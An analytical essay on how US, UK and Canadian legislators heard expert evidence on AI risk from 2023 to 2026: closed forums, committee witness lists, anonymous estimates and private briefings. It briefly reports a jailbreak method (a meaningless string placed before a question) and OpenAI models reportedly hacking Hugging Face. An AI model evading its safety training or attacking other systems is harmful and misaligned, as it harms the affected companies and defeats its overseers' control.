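By the end of the morning, much of the disagreement was already missing from Schumer's summary. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023) listed four points on which "we can all agree", including that research on alignment was key to decreasing existential risk from AI. Ng had written that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction, so he probably did not agree that this risk was significant.

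Fortune (2023) called the forums a rare instance of bipartisan agreement. The following May, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group issued a 31-page policy roadmap meant to identify "areas of consensus" for committees to work on. The best known is a target of at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI.

The four senators mention "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction. In the section on risks, they urge companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fail industry standards. They ask committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, and to work out when the government should require tests before release. They do not say how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it might be. The eighth forum's title has become "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

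AGI gets one paragraph, in the section on national security. The senators note that there is a lot of uncertainty about AGI and no agreed definition. They ask committees to define it with the help of experts, and to characterise "both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks". This is a much better question than p(doom) because it separates the chance of AGI from the harm it might do. But the senators leave the work to the committees whose hearings Schumer had found inadequate, and they don't suggest a method, such as a survey.

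The disagreement appears on page 30, where a summary of the eighth forum reports that guests "varied substantially in their level of concern", with some very optimistic and others quite worried. The summary gives no names and omits both Schumer's request for numbers and the guests' estimates, which ranged from zero to double digits.

The summary of the ninth forum, on national security, leaves out more. It says that the guests agreed on the need for robust investment in AI. But Matthew Biggs, a union president who attended, told Miller that he had pushed back when companies asked the government for big bets on AI, and had called for strict oversight of the money. The summary omits his objections, as well as two civil liberties groups' written criticism of exemptions for security agencies.

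### Were closed doors worth it?

People may say things in private that they would not say on camera, and senators may ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask in public. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger" and had learned a lot. Schumer's question is also some evidence for this view, because a majority leader seems unlikely to ask 17 people on live television for the probability that humanity is doomed, and a company's representative seems even less likely to answer directly.

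However, privacy seems to have made little difference to the guests whose responses are known. Bourgon, Russell and Omaar all discussed their answers on the record with a reporter within two days. The guests who reportedly said zero remain unidentified. If some of them did work for AI companies, their answers were the ones that most needed public follow-up questions.

A freer format also favours talkative guests. Several guests at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, who ran the controversial facial recognition company Clearview AI, had got a notable amount of speaking time, partly because of the format. Dominique Harrison wanted to respond to banks' claims about the benefits of AI but did not get another chance to speak. A chair enforcing a five-minute limit would have disrupted some of the conversation but divided the time more evenly.

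The greater disadvantage was to everyone who was absent, including more than 90 senators for the eighth forum. They could read the published statements, which made the forums more open than private briefings without such statements. But they had to rely on the hosts' summaries and a few interviews to learn what the guests said to each other, which was the point of holding a forum.

The hosts could have kept the forum closed and still published the 17 answers anonymously, alongside a clearer version of the question. Readers would have guessed some of the names, and 17 guests picked by four senators are not a fair sample of the field. But the rest of the Senate would have known whether most answers were close to zero or to 50 per cent.

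## The UK Parliament's inquiry into large language models, 2023-2024

While Schumer was holding closed forums in the autumn of 2023, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, questioned AI experts in public. It published its conclusions with footnotes to the evidence, so readers can check how it reached its view on catastrophic risk.

### How a select committee finds its experts

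The Lords Communications and Digital Committee is a select committee, a group of members who investigate a subject and report to Parliament. It had 13 members and was chaired by Baroness Stowell. It opened its inquiry in July 2023 with a call for evidence, which invited anyone to send in written evidence. The call set out six questions, including how large language models would develop over the next three years and what the greatest risks would be in that time.

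The inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, gives 5 September as the deadline for evidence. The committee also accepted late evidence from Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation, which apologised for the delay.

The committee also invited witnesses as a body, whereas in the US Congress each party picks its own. Submitting written evidence was one way to get noticed. NCC Group's *Security of large language models (LLMs)* (2023) says that the cybersecurity firm submitted evidence in early September and that its chief scientist testified before the committee later that month. About half of the witnesses, or their employers, also submitted written evidence.

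Three staff worked on the inquiry with Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. He was its specialist adviser, an outside expert whom a committee takes on for one inquiry. An adviser is a cheap way to get some of the in-house expertise that Congress lost in 1995. But an adviser's advice isn't part of the published evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much Wooldridge shaped the witness list or the conclusions.

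At the end, the members agree on a report with recommendations, and Parliament expects the government to reply within two months.

### Who wrote and who spoke

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) lists 41 people who testified and 119 written submissions. The table sorts them by employer or author.

| Sector | Written submissions | Oral witnesses |
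|---|---|---|
| Companies | 31 (26%) | 17 (41%) |
| Trade bodies, unions and rights-holders' groups | 28 (24%) | 2 (5%) |
| Government, regulators and other public bodies | 20 (17%) | 9 (22%) |
| Universities | 19 (16%) | 8 (20%) |
| Institutes, charities and professional bodies | 18 (15%) | 5 (12%) |
| Individuals | 3 (3%) | 0 |

Some witnesses fit two rows of the table. Phil Blunsom counts as a company witness because the committee listed him as chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models, but he was also a professor at Oxford.

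Companies made up a much larger share of the witnesses at the hearings than of those who submitted written evidence. The open call therefore broadened the written evidence more than the hearings. Many of those who responded to the call had something at stake. Of the 28 submissions from trade bodies, unions and rights-holders' groups, 22 came from the creative industries, such as publishers, authors and musicians, who were worried about AI companies using their work. The inquiry's report included a chapter on this issue, under the heading of copyright.

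People who feared human extinction were less organised, or less interested. The list includes no submission from the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, or from the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction, though the committee cited the Center's web pages. An open call can find experts whom staff would not have thought of, but the replies are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

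Nine officials testified, compared with none at the Senate subcommittee's six AI hearings. The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, appeared last, so members could put earlier witnesses' criticisms to him.

Stuart Russell testified to the Lords in September, between his Senate hearing and Schumer's eighth forum, so three groups of legislators heard his warning within five months. The London-based Alan Turing Institute supplied two witnesses, and both of the committee's visits were also in London, one to the software company Intuit and the other to Google and University College London.

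### Tracing the three-year forecast

The committee defined its terms better than Schumer did. It borrowed a scale from the government's National Risk Register, on which a "catastrophic" event means more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It treated existential risk separately, as a global threat to human life.

The committee concluded that catastrophes on this scale were "not likely within three years", but that it could not rule them out. It wrote that most of its evidence supported this view. The footnote to that sentence cites two questions from one hearing and written evidence from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the government's technology department. Three of these five organisations build the models. At the start of the same chapter, the committee had noted that some organisations may have an interest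 in emphasising or downplaying risk.

At the 19 September hearing, Stowell asked Blunsom and Russell about existential risk and what a dangerous system would need (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Neither man estimated the chance of a disaster that killed a thousand people within three years, so these two questions don't support the forecast.

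Baroness Harding then asked about the next one to three years. Chris Anley of NCC Group said the increase in cybersecurity risk so far was small to moderate. Russell said some American security officials were worried about terrorists using the models to develop biological weapons. He also said his group could get past the models' safety training by putting a meaningless string of text before a question. None of the four witnesses gave a probability.

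The footnote also contains a trivial error. It cites OpenAI's evidence as LLM0013, which came from a body called AI Governance, instead of LLM0113 (OpenAI, 2024).

The written submissions may support the forecast, so it may still have been sound. But "the majority of our evidence" suggests that the committee tallied the views of 119 submissions and 41 witnesses, and it cites much narrower support.

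Its other main finding on catastrophe is better supported. Baroness Fraser asked Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, whether Britain had warning indicators for AI like those for pandemics. McLean replied that there could be none yet, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the path from the present to a catastrophe (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 28 November 2023). She said she could spell out every step from the previous day's case of swine flu to a pandemic.

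The committee reported this accurately, called it an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to work on indicators. But it is hard to reconcile with the forecast, because if nobody can describe the steps to a catastrophe, it is difficult to be confident that they will take more than three years.

### How "disputed" became "exaggerated"

The committee's conclusions about existential risk went further than its evidence. It found a "remote chance" of an existential disaster, and thought it "almost certain" that none would happen within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade. These likelihoods have no footnote. They follow a summary of evidence from Blunsom, Russell, Microsoft, researchers at Oxford and some surveys. None of that evidence includes a ten-year probability of extinction. In its call for evidence, the committee had asked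 only about the next three years.

The phrases may conflict. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which a "remote chance" is at most about 5 per cent and "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent, so a disaster that is highly likely not to happen within ten years still has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening in that time, which is more than remote. The committee doesn't explain in its chapter on risk whether it meant the phrases in this sense.

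Blunsom was the main witness for the reassuring view. He told the committee that he did not see a strong existential risk from large language models, at least not one that needed a national response like those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. His claim covered only large language models, and Russell said he "would not completely disagree" with it for current models.

Russell was more worried about what would come after language models. He thought they were one piece of the puzzle, and the biggest missing piece was the ability to make and carry out long-term plans in the real world. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to work out what to do. He was "a little more conservative", but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

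In its chapter on risk, the committee quoted Russell's remark about 20 years but left out the five-year estimate. It had some reason to do so, since the shorter estimate was second-hand and Russell did not name the people who held it. But that estimate was the clearest sign in the exchange of how widely expert opinion varied. Without it, Russell seems to be among the most worried experts, though by his own account he was nearer the middle.

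The committee's wording also became more dismissive of existential risk in the shorter sections of the report. In the body of the chapter, the committee called the threat "highly disputed" and a concern for "some in the expert community". It added that several people thought the subject was a distraction, citing a lawyer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a company called Kairoi. In the formal conclusion, the members hoped that concerns about existential risk would decline. In the executive summary, which most busy legislators would read first, they wrote that the concerns "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers".

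The chapter does not show that they are exaggerated. Russell had not claimed that the chatbots of 2023 were about to wipe out humanity, which would probably have been an exaggeration. The UK Government had been more careful in an October 2023 paper that the committee cited, writing that many experts considered an existential threat highly unlikely, but that there was not enough evidence to rule it out.

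Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* welcomed the committee's call to "reject the safety panic". The firm behind the press is run by Nathan Benaich, an investor who had testified about the benefits of AI. This reading of the committee's position was selective. The committee did think the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety, although McLean had disputed a similar point when Lord Kamall put it to her. But the committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and called it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms.

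The government took three months to reply. Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, agreed in a covering letter of 17 April 2024 that language models would bring change comparable to the invention of the internet. The UK Parliament website gives 2 May as the publication date of the full response. The Lords did not debate the report until that November.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The forecast's three-year period ends in February 2027. By early December 2026, no disaster caused by AI had killed a thousand people in Britain, so the forecast will probably prove correct. That would be little evidence that the method behind it was sound, because "not likely" could mean a probability of 2 per cent or 30 per cent.

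The committee's predictions about smaller harms are easier to judge. It expected language models and similar tools mostly to make existing crimes easier and cheaper, and one of its main examples was sexual images of children. Two and a half years later, another parliamentary committee heard about the same kind of harm in deepfake sexual images of women and girls.

The decade-long judgement now looks less secure. The Lords had cited Russell's point that AI could not make and execute long-term plans as one reason why systems that could threaten humanity did not yet exist. By September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) was describing AI "agents" that make decisions and work alone or together towards an objective. This removes part of the reassurance with more than seven years of the decade left, although it doesn't mean that AI could now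 cause human extinction.

### The call for an AI bill

That committee, which includes MPs and peers, reached a very different conclusion from the Lords. On 14 September 2026 it called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions and a requirement that developers and the organisations using their systems check for harm.

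It gathered evidence in much the same way. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025) dates its call for evidence from 25 July to 5 September 2025, and more than 70 submissions came in. Its adviser was Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at Birmingham. It held ten oral sessions, and its remit shows in the guest list:

- **Campaigners and lawyers:** Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, the legal charity JUSTICE, a barrister from Garden Court Chambers and the Law Society.
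- **Regulators:** the communications, data protection and equality watchdogs.
- **Companies and AI researchers:** Google, Microsoft, Meta, the start-up Locai Labs, the consultancy Good Tech Advisory and LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded.
- **Government:** Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI.

The choice of committee probably explains some of the gap between the two reports, though AI had also changed greatly by 2026. A human rights committee tends to hear more from rights lawyers, while the Lords committee, which covers media and digital business, heard more from firms. Ban and colleagues found a similar pattern among US committees.

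Extinction also came up in the second inquiry. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Alton (2025) describes quoting Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats while chairing a session. The summary of the final report is about discrimination, privacy and how people can get redress. In it, the members did not call fears of extinction exaggerated or estimate the risk.

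Ministers had said little about their plans before the report appeared. In a Lords debate that January, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government's spokesperson promised further action on AI but was "unable to speculate on any further legislation". The formal reply to the call for a bill was due by 14 November 2026, though the Lords committee's experience in 2024 suggests that ministers do not keep strictly to such deadlines.

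## Private briefings and unnamed experts on AI, 2024-2026

Readers of the Lords report can use its footnotes to trace a conclusion to the witness behind it. Much of what legislators hear about AI can't be traced this way. Private briefings, unnamed warnings and anonymous comments withhold different information, though people often group them together as private advice. When a well-known expert briefs legislators in private, the public may not learn what was said. When someone else publishes a company employee's warning without a name, readers don't know who gave it. When a legislator anonymously tells a reporter what they think of an expert, readers don't know which legislator holds that opinion.

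| Example | Expert's name | Expert's words | Legislators' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI's interviews with company staff, 2024 | Withheld | Extracts that Gladstone chose | None involved |
| A member of Congress on Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Public | Public | Withheld |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's briefing, September 2026 | Public | No transcript | No official list |

### Gladstone's interviews with company staff

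In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs American officials on AI, published an action plan that the State Department had commissioned for $250,000. Time magazine reported that the plan took its three authors more than a year and that they spoke to more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A disclaimer said that the plan did not represent the government's views, but headlines that call such a report "government-commissioned" can obscure this.

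Some of the company staff privately gave Gladstone their own estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. According to CNN, the estimates ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, and Gladstone cautioned that they were informal and probably biased.

These figures are startling for a single year, but readers can conclude very little from them. A range of 4 to 20 per cent could come from two people or from forty. Readers do not know what jobs these people did, or whether Gladstone met them through colleagues who were already worried. The wording is also vague. Both the death of millions and the theft of a powerful model might count as global and irreversible, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

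No such catastrophe happened in 2024, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates. If the true chance was 20 per cent, there was still an 80 per cent chance that none would happen.

The employees had good reason to stay anonymous. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back equity that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. Anonymity isn't the main problem, because readers can judge a survey without knowing who answered it, as long as the researchers report how many people they asked, how they chose them and what the question was.

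A public document can also make an alarming case without unnamed sources. In August 2026 Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote to AI companies to demand a pause and quoted their own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, and OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" under certain conditions. TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* reports that he also quoted Yoshua Bengio by name. Anyone can look up the companies' promises, ask Bengio what he meant, and then debate Sanders's own claim that AI had already reached the critical threshold.

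### Campaign groups and fellows

Campaign groups also hold many private briefings. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians since late 2024. Just over a third were MPs (roughly 25 of the 650 at Westminster), about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

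ControlAI did this count itself, and outsiders can't easily check it because British lobbying rules don't require a group's own staff to report a meeting with a backbench MP. Its other well-known count, of the more than 100 parliamentarians who had backed its campaign statement by December 2025, is easier to verify because the group publishes their names. The statement mentions extinction risk only to note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called it a global priority, so a politician could sign without holding any view on how likely extinction is. The signatures are therefore better evidence of support for regulation than of fear of catastrophe, and they don't show how many of the people ControlAI briefed were unconvinced.

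Experts also reach legislators by working in their offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, places fellows with knowledge of AI in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays them. Politico reported in October 2023 that much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics told Politico that donors who feared an AI catastrophe were steering Congress away from harms AI was already causing and towards licensing rules that might suit the leading companies. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that its funders did not choose the fellows or where they worked.

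The reply answers the charge that donors direct individual fellows, but not fully the milder worry that people who apply for such a fellowship may already know the same researchers and have read the same papers. In 1975 Larry Horowitz found two of Senator Kennedy's four witnesses on recombinant DNA among his own acquaintances at Stanford, without direction from a donor. A fellow who drafts a list of possible witnesses on AI will probably start with people they know too.

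Yet an office without a fellow may have nobody who can tell a good AI researcher from one who only sounds confident. It would then depend more on lobbyists, whose employers have a more direct interest in the law. But Politico reported in December 2023 that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had also helped to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress could at least publish who pays each fellow. The House's Truth in Testimony rule requires witnesses to disclose some interests, but it does not cover the staff who suggest those witnesses.

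### Coxon's warning and Congress's reaction

By September 2026 some company staff were saying in public, under their own names, the kind of thing Gladstone's sources had said in private. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that several current Anthropic employees agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who repeated the claim almost word for word, and Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction could come "in the next few years".

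Coxon's warning was easier to believe because it had cost him money, but it was a claim about what other people think, and it gave no probability. "Could" can mean a 1 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance, and a few colleagues who reply on social media are not a representative sample of the people who build AI. The date also became vaguer as the warning spread. Coxon's date, the end of the decade, was about four years away. Solender's article opens with warnings about "the next decade", and Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) refers to fears that AI could wipe out humanity "in a decade", both of which allow ten years.

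Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced the bill with Lieu, asked for "prudent policymaking" and said that AI needed to flourish. Little could happen quickly because the House had only four more days in session before the November election. Its Republican leaders also showed no sign of planning a broad AI bill.

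Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that regulating AI was straightforward because everyone, including the industry, wanted it. But company leaders can all say they favour regulation and still want quite different laws. A few days later, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because they feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

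Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked the idea because such a panel might take work from their own committees, but that overlap could help it find witnesses. Ban and colleagues found that existing committees tend to hear different kinds of people. A select committee could call all of these kinds and learn the subject over many sessions. It would also give one chair and one staff a great deal of control over which experts Congress hears.

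One Democrat who was unmoved by Coxon spoke to Solender anonymously. As a committee's ranking member, this legislator had a say in choosing minority witnesses. "I think he's wrong," the legislator said, adding that anyone who arrives with such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". The legislator liked the idea of a select committee because it would be a waste to have their own staff learn about AI in depth when another panel could "do that work for me".

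Because the member is unnamed, readers can't tell whether the member's committee has anything to do with AI, or whether the remark reflects many conversations with experts or only a few. It is also the opinion of one legislator among several hundred. But it is unusually candid about how a member with influence over witness lists judges experts, and few politicians would say on the record that their staff should not spend time on AI.

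### Why experts might soften or sharpen their warnings

If other legislators react in the same way, experts who think catastrophe is likely have a reason to understate the risk, while those who think it very unlikely lose nothing by saying so. Legislators would then hear lower estimates than the ones experts hold.

The ten experts imagined earlier gave estimates of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. If the three most worried each said 10 per cent instead, to protect their standing, the median would stay at 5 per cent but the average would fall from 16.7 to 5.7 per cent. A legislator who heard all ten would conclude that nobody put the danger above one in ten, and would miss the estimates that matter most when deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster.

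There is a little evidence that experts hold back. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said he tried to raise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at a forum on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* reports that another speaker advised leaving it out. Some guests at the eighth Senate forum in 2023 also seemed less alarmed than Schumer had expected. He had no way to tell whether they really were calmer or thought that he, as majority leader, would prefer a calm answer.

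Experts also have a reason to give high estimates of risk. Coxon's post appeared in a letter to senators within about a day, and a researcher who had put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent would probably not have got the same attention. Not all experts tone down their views in front of legislators. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a subcommittee in public that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. That was a bold forecast, although it was of a step towards superintelligence rather than a catastrophe.

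The ranking member had some grounds for suspicion, since the gloomiest forecasts about the Year 2000 problem were much too high. But if a member discounts every expert who gives a high estimate, no expert could ever persuade that member that the danger was large. It would be better to ask for the experts' reasoning and judge that.

### Sanders's hour with three experts

Sanders reacted to Coxon in the opposite way. In a letter to fellow senators, he pointed to Coxon's post and announced a private briefing with "some of the leading experts in the world". Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, gave the time as 4 to 5 p.m. on 16 September and listed the speakers as Tegmark; the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's models hacked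 another company, Hugging Face. Divided equally, the hour allowed twenty minutes per speaker, including questions.

Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. This avoided the problem at Schumer's first forum, which executives dominated, but it also meant that nobody from OpenAI was there to answer questions about the hack.

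The bigger gap was the lack of a sceptic. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and Tegmark has said his own estimate is higher. Cotra could describe what the models had done, so she was probably the most useful of the three to a senator who distrusted forecasts. But senators heard nobody like Andrew Ng, who had put the danger at one in ten million. Sanders called the briefing bipartisan, meaning that he had invited both parties, but this did not ensure that they heard both sides of the scientific argument.

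Sanders had taken a similar approach in public. At an earlier panel with American and Chinese scientists, he asked whether people like Hinton were exaggerating when they gave odds of 10 to 20 per cent. All four panellists said such warnings were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. The question invited agreement rather than a number from each panellist. But the newsletter Pekingnology published a full transcript, so anyone can check his wording. Critics could also respond, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat was letting another country set the global standard for AI.

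Sanders also said at that panel that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. His claim overlooked the 2023 forums, one of which was almost entirely about it, and the briefings that came before them. The Senate AI Working Group reports that senators had three educational briefings that summer, ending with the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. The case for closing Sanders's briefing was weaker than for a classified session, which has to be closed, because his speakers often say the same things in public. Senators may, however, ask more basic questions when no camera is running.

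One senator arranged the event, so the Senate's rules on transcripts and minority witnesses at committee hearings did not apply to it. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, nevertheless called it a "hearing". Josh Hawley, meanwhile, was demanding openness about the same hack. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes him as writing that Americans "deserve to know the details".

The speakers' comments to reporters are a poor substitute for a transcript. Fourlis (2026), in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost, reports that Hinton warned on his way out that there was "a year maybe" left to set limits. According to an AI-written summary above the article, Hinton proposed a law to require shut-off mechanisms, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

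The summary seems to have merged two events. Fox News reports that Paul objected on the Senate floor that Wednesday night, blocking a kill-switch bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy. Hinton told CNN the same week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Hinton could consistently support such a law as a stopgap while doubting that it would work for long. A senator who missed the briefing has no record of whether Hinton recommended such a law there.

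Tegmark told Fox News Digital how he thought the week had gone. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that he thought lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines. He may be right about the lawmakers, but he is not the best judge of how well they received his own side's message.

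No official list shows which senators attended the briefing. By contrast, a Canadian Senate committee heard Hinton in public as part of a study of AI. The Senate of Canada published a transcript in which the members introduce themselves, so readers can confirm that Senator Margo Greenwood of British Columbia was there and can see what Hinton told her.

Paul blocked Kennedy's bill partly because he wanted more evidence. He told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the floor, and that Congress should first hear from people who work in it. Sanders's briefing could not meet that demand, because it had no company speakers and produced nothing that Paul's colleagues could cite. The News International reports that someone cited Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent on the Senate floor, which put it on the public record. But members could not ask Hinton there,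 as they could at a hearing, what period the estimate covered or how he had arrived at it.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September, a week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The ban would be permanent, and a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

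Sanders had announced by 11 September, five days before the experts spoke, that he and Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, so the briefing can't have given him the idea. His choice of speakers looks more like an effort to build support, which Ban and colleagues associate with hearings on bills. The briefing could still have been useful to the senators who came. Diermeier and Feddersen argued that a committee that has already decided can still inform the rest of the chamber, but their argument depends on the chamber seeing what the committee heard.

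The prison term also raises the question of what counts as a superintelligence, which three speakers could hardly have settled in an hour. A prosecutor would have to show that a company had built one, or tried to, and experts do not agree on the definition. Kokotajlo described it to senators as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. A system that beat every human at research but failed at some everyday task would not meet that definition, and might still be dangerous.

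The briefing had no visible effect on the more moderate negotiations in the Senate. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether any bipartisan bill would appear before the election.

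## Three AI hearings in 2026 and their witnesses

Three public hearings on AI took place between 3 March and 5 October 2026. They left much fuller records than Sanders's private briefing that September, for which absent senators had no transcript to read. Comparing the three shows how much a chair decides by choosing a hearing's title and witnesses.

| | US Senate, 3 March | US Senate, 30 September | New York City Council, 5 October |
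|---|---|---|---|
| Title or subject | "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care" | "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" | AI safety, before the full council |
| Chair | Ted Budd, North Carolina Republican | Josh Hawley, Missouri Republican | Speaker Julie Menin, with council member Carmen De La Rosa |
| Purpose | Examine how AI can improve lives, create jobs and help the economy grow | Examine attacks by AI agents and who should answer for the damage | Examine AI's risks and review ten bills |
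| Witnesses | Demetri Giannikopoulos, Rad AI; Brittany Ng, Siemens Digital Industries Software; Damion Shelton, Agility Robotics; Mark Muro, Brookings Institution | Chris Painter, METR; Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research; Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project; Paul Ohm, Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette, Dragos | Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic; Daniel Kokotajlo; Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind; staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
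| Asked but absent | Nobody known | Sam Altman, OpenAI | SpaceXAI |

### Budd's hearing on useful AI

Senator Budd chaired a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. In *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026), the committee promised witnesses who would "highlight real-world AI success stories". In the same notice, Ted Cruz, who chaired the full committee, gave changes in the job market and the use of AI online by children and teenagers as examples of risk.

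Three of the four witnesses worked for companies that sell AI products or robots. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) includes some of the figures they cited. Brittany Ng said industrial AI had cut machine downtime by 50 per cent and reached 99.99 per cent accuracy in quality control. Giannikopoulos, whose company makes software for radiologists, said diagnostic errors killed or permanently disabled an estimated 800,000 Americans a year.

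Ten senators asked questions, mostly about jobs, training, data and shipbuilding, according to a detailed summary by Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter that covers congressional hearings. The summary contains no question about severe risk, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, came closest when he asked how Rad AI tested its products and whether independent evaluation could build trust. Giannikopoulos said that radiologists led the design and that the company checked the software with clinicians. That answer is reasonable for a tool that flags findings for a doctor, but it has little bearing on systems that act on their own.

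Two Republicans raised failed forecasts. Bernie Moreno argued that earlier predictions of mass job losses from automation had not come true. Budd asked why people had been wrong to predict that AI would eliminate radiologists, and what this implied for other forecasts about AI. Giannikopoulos replied that reading scans takes human judgement. These failures are a fair reason to be wary of confident predictions, but the failed predictions were about jobs, and Giannikopoulos had a commercial interest in radiologists keeping their jobs.

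Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was more worried. She cited reports that federal officials had pressed AI companies to deploy systems without proper safeguards, and that the government had labelled Anthropic a security risk after it refused to support some uses. Nobody on the panel worked for Anthropic or the government, so the witnesses were unlikely to tell her more about the dispute. She also said workers should help design the AI they use, but no union testified. The day before the hearing, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had sent the committee written comments asking for formal safety standards.

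A hearing on useful AI is reasonable. Congress makes laws for hospitals and shipyards too, and Brittany Ng probably knows more about shipyards than anyone who forecasts catastrophes. But a senator who relied on this hearing would have had precise figures for AI's benefits, mostly from people selling it, and none for its worst risks. Budd had also dismissed part of the debate in advance by calling the hearing "Less Hype, More Help".

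### The Hugging Face incident

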